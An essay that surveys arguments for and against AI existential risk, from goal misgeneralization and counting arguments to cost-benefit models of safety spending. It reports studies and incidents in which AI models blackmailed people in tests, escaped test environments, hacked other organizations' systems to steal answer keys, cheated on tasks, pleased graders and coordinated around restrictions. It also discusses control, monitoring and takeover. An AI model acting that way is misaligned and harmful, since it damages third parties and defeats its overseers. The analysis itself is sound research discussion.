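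Natural selection favors genes that spread, so it has, loosely speaking, trained animals to leave descendants. But it produced people who mostly want other things, such as food and love, that used to lead to descendants. Once people had contraception, many chose to have few children or none. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise produce a system with a different goal, and the difference might become obvious only once the system had options it lacked in training.

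A modest version of this analogy is respectable in machine learning. Langosco and colleagues use it in their paper, published at one of the field's leading conferences, and credit 2010 work by Singh and colleagues. That work also found that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better at its true task when it is trained on an easier, correlated goal instead.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) disputes a related use of the analogy, as evidence that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, but its main point also applies to goals. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation, so selection has little direct influence on what an adult human values. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior,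 and developers can watch the results and change the rewards.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that ruling out every case with a different mechanism would rule out most comparisons with past events. One reply is that two cases can look alike but have such different causes that neither is evidence about the other. Both points are fair, and the value of the analogy with evolution depends on whether the difference in mechanism affects goals.

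Even if the analogy between evolution and AI training holds, it is not enough to support the strong form of the premise. Most people still want things that go along with leaving descendants, and many want children, so human goals diverge only partly from reproductive success. The analogy's main advantage over CoinRun is that evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence without human help. But it is a single case, and nobody was checking the results against an intended goal.

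### Counting possible goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the other argument for this premise, which is that the goals compatible with human survival occupy "only a tiny corner" of the vast space of goals a superintelligent AI could have. Unless there is good reason to think that training favors that corner, the argument goes, the AI will almost certainly end up outside it.

A simple formula shows what this argument leaves out:

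odds of a bad goal = (B ÷ G) × (b ÷ g)

Here B and G are the numbers of bad and good goals, and b and g are the average chances that training produces any particular bad or good goal. Suppose there are a million bad goals for every good one. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the odds of a bad goal are a million to one. If it is a million times likelier to produce a particular good goal than a particular bad one, the odds are even. Counting goals gives B ÷ G but not b ÷ g, which is also needed to calculate the odds.

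Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that counting can lead to badly wrong predictions. They criticize a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discussed, about systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later, but the objection applies more widely. They describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to get all the examples right and answer the other problems arbitrarily has about 430 million digits. Virtually all of these ways get most new problems wrong. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, yet such networks do generalize.

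Researchers have deliberately trained bad networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these networks, although they lie close to the good ones. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Neither evolution's proteins nor training's goals are drawn at random.

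Defenders have two main replies. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to go wrong, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why it won't. He admits that this is "not especially principled", and it is much too weak to support near-certainty. The better reply is that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that work, which they could do because they could test networks on new problems with known answers. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI powerful enough to overrule humanity. This is a serious point about the limits of testing, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible goals.

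Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI may not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue, because there are many ways to perform well in training. There is good evidence for this claim. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. The final training did not determine the models' values by itself, but the developers' choice of documents influenced them, so developers partly control which values a model adopts.

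### Learning from human text

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a hidden goal separate from its behavior. In their view, a goal is a convenient way to describe a pattern of behavior, and training teaches models to imitate the patterns in their data. Much of that data shows people pursuing ordinary goals. Pessimists sometimes compare a language model to an actress, who can play a character convincingly without sharing the character's motives. Belrose and Pope say the claim that a model contains such an actress is unfalsifiable.

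Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. If most black dots are flies, the frog eats either way, and Belrose and Pope think the question doesn't need an answer. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to face. But the CoinRun agent also behaved well until the situation changed. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and a system far more capable than any before it will face many such situations.

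Learning from human text may make wholly alien goals less likely, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. Human text also contains a lot of fiction about AI turning on people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that this helps explain why some Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. Where safety training had left a gap, the models seem to have fallen back on how AIs behave in stories. They behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

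### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that behaves well may be aiming at what its developers want or at whatever its grader rewards, and as long as the two agree, its behavior looks the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then calculated:

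grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it

The style is the one the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the leaders, and near zero for one that ignores both.

The researchers applied this method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. In another test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, the researchers also measured an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization,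 had trained to cheat. Its gap on one style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

These results show that something like goal misgeneralization can occur in large language models as well as in small game-playing agents. Released models may behave differently, since the o3 versions had no safety training and came from a single run.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) studied how far such a tendency can spread. They trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' computers to steal an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But when there was no clear grader to satisfy, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond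 the current task.

This is strong evidence that flawed training can lead to serious harm, but much weaker evidence that it leads to goals incompatible with human survival. A far more capable system might still try to take control of its grader and of anyone who could interfere. But Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that unintended motives, most notably reward-seeking, may well take few resources to satisfy, so developers could reduce an AI's incentive to take power by giving it some of what it wants. If that is right, people could coexist with a system that has the wrong goals.

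### How much developers can change

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

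Cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. These estimates are imprecise, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

A nearly eightyfold difference between models suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, which counts against the idea that cheating is unavoidable with current methods. But the test measures behavior, not goals, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may do well on alignment tests because it aims to please graders.

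Kutasov and colleagues give more direct evidence of which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, then tried several kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
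| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They still worked as well as the larger set, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and led to better results on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

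In the same work, some training generalized poorly. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. In another experiment, leaving out just one step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, raised the rate of misaligned behavior from about 1% to 19%. Good training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar situations, but developers often have to run experiments to find out which training does.

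### Who accepts the strong form

Machine-learning researchers broadly accept that training can produce unintended behavior, and experiments have demonstrated unintended goals in simple settings. Researchers disagree about whether the problem will remain serious in very capable systems. Those who hold the strong form of the premise are mostly in the alignment community, where many others, including Carlsmith, reject it.

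Critics and defenders of the evolution analogy and the counting argument have also debated them mostly on LessWrong and related forums. One exception is El Louadi, who argues that models' flattery of users shows too much deference to people, not the cold pursuit of power that pessimists predict. But Ngo and colleagues would also expect flattery from a system that people reward for pleasing them. El Louadi adds that nobody had observed lethal misalignment by November 2025, which is true but is weak evidence about systems that did not yet exist.

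*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that good behavior in current models is poor evidence about superhuman ones, because the situation that matters has not yet arisen, but then blackmail and cheating in current models would also be poor evidence for the strong form of the premise.

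## The premise that failures will not be caught and corrected in time

Engineers have made most technologies safer by learning from failures. When boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and later designs were better. AI companies work in much the same way. For example, Anthropic changed its training after its models blackmailed people in tests. So even if training often gives AI systems the wrong goals, this leads to catastrophe only if people fail to notice and correct those goals before some system becomes too powerful to stop.

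In the strong form of this premise, the first serious failure of a superintelligent system would be final. Part of this is true by definition, and even LeCun could accept it. The substantive claim is that no smaller failure will come first and teach people how to prevent the fatal one. It rests on three assumptions:

- AI improves so suddenly that methods for controlling one system fail on the next.
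- A misaligned system hides its goals until it can win.
- One system, or a coalition of systems, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, including other AI.

Sudden progress and concealment are both reasons to expect no warning, so the argument may need only one of them. In either case, it also needs the premise that the AI system would have a decisive advantage, because a failed takeover attempt would give people a warning and a second chance.

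Concealment also depends partly on sudden progress. If AI improves gradually, some system will probably be clever enough to try hiding its goals before any is clever enough to succeed, and developers could learn from catching it. They could also respond badly, by training the model until it no longer shows signs of deception but still deceives.

Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't need the single-chance claim, because it allows for a series of smaller disasters that people fail to contain.

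### The case for expecting repair

LeCun is optimistic because he expects gradual development, countermeasures, and good AI systems that can stop rogue ones. Other optimists add that a frightening but limited accident, or "warning shot", could push governments to act.

The incidents of 2026 partially tested these expectations. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan think such incidents support their view that problems emerge gradually, because the agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Known control methods, which are security measures that limit what an AI can do regardless of its goals, would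 have prevented the break-in.

The public reaction was also strong. METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" on September 30 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest in it. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against relying on control without alignment.

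The incidents give mixed support to the hope that AI systems will police each other. Some OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, so AI systems can also cooperate in breaking rules. But these agents all came from one company, and systems built by rivals might behave differently.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count AI systems as "extremely powerful" if they could threaten human survival, which may not require superintelligence. In each of their four "survival stories", one of the premises is false.

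| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult | Progress has been rapid, with enormous talent and money behind it, and AI may help improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | People disagree about the danger, and companies and countries are racing for the benefits |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control |
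| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that wants to destroy humanity | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks accumulate |

Catching and correcting failures matters most in the stories about bans and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to a ban, but small accidents are unlikely to persuade anyone and large ones are less likely to happen. A ban is also more likely if AI clearly caused the accident and a small change to the system would not have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

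Preventing accidents could therefore make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the measure and destroys humanity. They want more work on turning accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let any given accident happen.

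Their pessimism about oversight depends heavily on the period they consider, which is a few thousand years. If the chance of a fatal failure is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is about 5% over 50 years, 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000 years. Oversight that would very likely fail over 3,000 years might therefore work fairly well for the rest of this century. These figures assume that the annual risk stays constant. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI could help make AI safer, but expect periods when new dangers outpace the safeguards. They also expect developers who have a safe system to give up some safety for more power.

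### From survival stories to a total risk

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail:

P(doom) = (1 − T) × (1 − C) × (1 − A) × (1 − O)

Here T, C, A and O are the chances of survival through a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Each is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. The results vary enormously:

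| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favors alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favors a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The preprint mistakenly calls this a difference in the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold.)

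Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and put the risk at 5% or more. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%.

Soares's complaint about multiplying stages also applies here, because the layers may fail for the same reason. Companies and countries too competitive to agree on a ban would probably also rush alignment and neglect oversight. Lowering the chances that alignment and oversight each succeed from 50% to 20% to account for this would raise the moderate optimist's total risk from 6.25% to 16%.

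### Svarc's reply

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that none of this shows why powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote their employers' interests, often at other people's expense. Svarc replies that the argument still needs a mechanism by which this would destroy humanity. Countries also pursue long-term goals, favor some people over others and come into conflict, but showing that they will destroy humanity would require a mechanism such as nuclear weapons and leaders likely to use them.

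Svarc thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to support the argument, for much the same reason that Thorstad gives. An AI could want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. The argument needs a much stronger premise, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't defend this premise.

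Svarc also finds their evidence about training weak. They cite a list of almost 100 alignment failures as evidence against training models by rewarding answers that people prefer, but half of the examples are older than that method. In a case from another paper they cite, a model's misaligned goal merely led it to ask an unnecessary question before doing some algebra. Experiments from 2026 provide more worrying examples, such as a Claude model that attacked other organizations' computers in simulations.

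One weakness of the comparison with countries is that governments need living people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, but an AI that could run the economy by itself would not. This removes one reason for the AI to show restraint, though it doesn't give it a motive to kill anyone.

Svarc challenges only what Cappelen and colleagues say about alignment and makes no claim about future AI's goals. If the moderate optimist accepted the objection and raised their estimate of the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, the total risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%.

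### Checkpoints for intervention

Critics in the popular press often argue that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as an argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to:

- build it
- give up control of the resources it needs
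- automate the whole economy
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction
- fail to shut it down

People could intervene at each stage. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would try to preserve humanity until machines could do all that work. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

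Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence offer little protection. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. But this argument relies on their definition of superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. People could still catch an AI that was brilliant at programming but poor at deception. The argument is therefore strongest if AI goes from today's uneven abilities to superiority in virtually every domain before anyone can react.

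The claim that people could not switch off a dangerous AI is in dispute. The "shutdown problem" is philosophers' term for the difficulty of building a useful AI that lets people turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading accounts of this problem support fears of an existential catastrophe, and concludes that understanding the problem more clearly may count against traditional arguments for existential risk.

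Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. They doubt that either will happen. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Uuk works for that institute.)

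### Recognition and response in 2026

Events since then support some of these doubts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth case, about seven months after it occurred in January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

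Experts may also disagree about whether AI has already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed such a threshold.

Companies have responded more than they did in 2023. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents. That is still far short of a worldwide ban. Cotra also warns that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

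Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that the company's safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment the company knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. Anthropic considers the second case very unlikely.

Three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than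 the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. Kapoor and Narayanan also observe that rogue agents are still far from causing serious harm, but they see this as an opportunity to build better controls. Whether people use that opportunity depends on how fast AI improves and how well companies and governments respond.

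### From lost control to extinction

People often treat losing control of AI as if it meant extinction. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction
- near-extinction, in which the population is drastically smaller for thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices
- loss of control, in which AI governs but people keep much of their freedom in private life

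They count only the last of these as survival. Carlsmith, by contrast, would probably count it as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

Some authors use "loss of control" for something much milder. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one researcher describes it as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening, for instance when models deceive evaluators. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents at Level 2 of its five warning levels, which start at normal operation. Level 2 covers isolated failures in real use. Someone can agree that AI has reached this level without expecting AI to cause deaths.

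The argument that losing control of AI would lead to extinction needs a reason why AI would kill people or take what they need to live. It might do so to get their resources or to stop them from switching it off. But people would pose little threat to an AI that had completely defeated them, and keeping them alive might take very few of its resources. Cappelen and colleagues imagine people living in something like a wildlife refuge. If Richards and colleagues are also right that AI will need people at first, the most dangerous period may be after it stops needing them but before they stop being a threat.

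This extra step lowers the probability of extinction. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for permanent disempowerment, and thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI in charge would kill everyone, should put the probability of extinction by this route at 2.5%.

AI could also cause extinction without anyone first losing control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by who intends to kill people: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Only one of these categories requires the AI to have that intent.

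### Who accepts the premise

Specialists in accidents and politics broadly accept that institutions can miss or ignore warnings. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later documented near misses with American nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed the AI incidents of 2026 on companies failing to take basic precautions, according to Kapoor and Narayanan.

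The single-chance claim has much narrower support. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity "likely gets only one chance" to respond correctly. They cite Bostrom, Dung and Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Academic philosophers such as Dung also discuss the claim, but its defenders are mainly in or close to the alignment community. Studies of past accidents don't establish it, since the near misses Sagan describes did not lead to nuclear war and gave people a chance to improve their safeguards.

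Carlsmith's argument can rely on the widely accepted point that institutions sometimes fail, although they would have to fail badly enough to lose control permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares need a much stronger premise to justify their near-certainty, because they must also rule out the possibility that a useful warning comes and people respond adequately.

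## Premises about value, probability and the far future

Someone can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe without accepting that reducing the risk is worth the money, or that it should come before other good causes. Longtermism is the best-known argument for putting it first.

### The astronomical-stakes argument

The best-known argument for longtermism, as summarized by Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, has three premises:

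1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives will be good on average.
3. Other things being equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.

If all three are true, extinction would be an overwhelming loss, mainly because of the people who would never exist.

Bostrom's version of the arithmetic supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for 100 years:

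10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the chance of extinction by just one in 100 million would then be worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

On this argument, a one-in-100-million reduction in risk is as good as saving 100 million people. If bed nets can save someone from malaria for about $5,000, saving that many people would cost about $500 billion. A government that followed this arithmetic would therefore pay almost $500 billion for the risk reduction before it bought any bed nets.

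Shulman and Thornley say that the argument "overshoots" because it would justify building underground colonies permanently cut off from everyone else, funded by cuts to pensions and medical care. A democratic government that tried this would lose most citizens' support. Some longtermists have more moderate reasons, such as a duty to earlier generations to continue what they began, but these offer little guidance on how much a government should spend.

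### Objections to the argument

The expected value calculation applies however small the probability is. A project with a one in 10²⁰ chance of securing 10³⁰ future lives has an expected value of ten billion lives, so it would rank above a project certain to save everyone now alive. Some philosophers accept this result, and others think it shows that expected value is a bad guide when probabilities are tiny. That objection has limited force against work on AI if the risk is several percent, as many researchers believe, but more force against a single grant or career, which can change the risk only slightly.

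Economists usually give benefits less weight the later they arrive. US agencies use annual discount rates of 2% to 7%. Even at 2%, a life saved in 500 years counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life saved today, so nearly all of the billion-year future gets almost no weight. One reason for discounting is that people can invest money and have more of it later, but this justifies discounting only money, not the welfare of later people. The other reason is pure time preference, caring less about something simply because it comes later. People often feel this way about their own lives, but many philosophers think it is a bad reason to discount the lives of others.

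Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated how much consumption a society should give up to remove the risk of extinction. They found that a more impatient society should give up less, but that even an almost negligible long-run risk would justify giving up a substantial share, especially if the society is patient and AI makes the economy grow quickly.

Many people also reject the premise that more good lives make the future better. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed. One difficulty for person-affecting views is explaining why it would be wrong to create someone whose life would contain only suffering.

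Thorstad's doubts are about the size of the stakes. Suppose that the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then:

(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and halving the risk in this century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the same change raises the expected future from 999 centuries to 999.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, because people who survive this century still face the risk in the next. Someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should expect a short future, which leaves less to protect. For humanity to expect Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk would have to average about one in ten million per century.

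Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, halving this century's risk adds about 1,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Some economists take seriously the idea of a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to endanger themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The argument for putting AI risk first then depends on a forecast that the danger will soon fall by a factor of thousands and stay low. Thorstad adds that the future population might remain far below what Earth could support, for instance if people choose to have small families.

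### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate from Ord's estimates that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

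US agencies already put a price on reducing small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the low end of its range was about $7 million.

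Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million and using a 7% discount rate, they estimate the benefit at $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if it excludes foreigners and later generations. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

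This total says little about AI, however. The costs they itemize come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Their cautious assumptions can also show how much that $10 billion would have to achieve by itself:

break-even reduction in extinction risk = C × (1 + d)¹⁰ ÷ (N × L × A)

Here C is the cost ($10 billion), d is the discount rate (7%), N is the US population (330 million), L is the value of a statistical life ($7 million), and A is the share of the benefit that goes to people already alive (80%). The result is:

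$10 billion × 1.97 ÷ (330 million × $7 million × 0.8) ≈ 0.000011

The spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction over the decade by about 1 in 94,000. This required reduction is small, but it is about a thousand times larger than the one-in-100-million reduction in the longtermist calculation.

The method has weaknesses. People reveal the value of a statistical life when they buy smoke alarms or take dangerous jobs, but those choices may be a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid everyone dying together. The $10 billion also excludes what people would lose if safety rules delayed useful AI. And Shulman and Thornley admit that they cannot fully defend their estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk.

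They also advise longtermists to campaign for this kind of policy, because voters could accept it and it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Longtermism would still be a reason to pay for a few extra things, such as refuges to help civilization recover. But an economist can check the calculation without sharing their longtermist motive.

### How much to spend, and how much to gamble

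Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per person.

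How much of this a country should actually spend depends on whether the money works. In Jones's model, the best share of output to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones first multiplies three deliberately low values: 0.01 for effectiveness (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. By this calculation, the country should spend about 1.8% of its output. In the full model, Jones's central assumptions give 15.8% a year for a decade, or 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

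Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, still giving no weight to future generations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. But in 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% makes the best amount zero even if the other central assumptions stay the same.

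One percent of US output is roughly $280 billion a year, so spending that much for a decade would cost about 280 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Jones's larger figures depend on safety work remaining useful even when enormous sums are spent on it. Nobody has tested this, so the model gives much stronger support for spending more than for spending any particular amount.

An earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Jones found that the answer depends heavily on how much good extra wealth does. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, however rich they already are. In that case, the gains from AI could justify a one in three chance of killing everyone. An alternative is:

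u(c) = ū − 1/c

Here c is consumption and ū is a constant. Going from 1 to 2 units of consumption adds 1/2 to utility, going from 2 to 4 adds only 1/4, and no amount of consumption can add more than 1 in total. People with this utility function would accept a risk of only about 2%. But if AI also halved death rates, Jones puts the acceptable risk at about 25%, because people would be accepting a chance of dying in exchange for a chance of much longer lives.

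Longtermism still matters in practice because it affects whether people support delaying AI. Counting only present lives gives governments a reason to pay for safety research, but it may also give people a reason to hurry AI development, since many of them will die before a slower and safer program produces any cures. A longtermist would wait, because a delay of a few decades is trivial compared with a billion years. An economist who counts only present lives could agree with the alignment community about funding safety research but disagree about pausing AI.

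### Whether anyone can put a number on it

All of these calculations need a probability. People in the alignment community often state a personal p(doom), which assumes that such a number is meaningful and useful for decisions. Someone can reject that premise and still think AI is dangerous.

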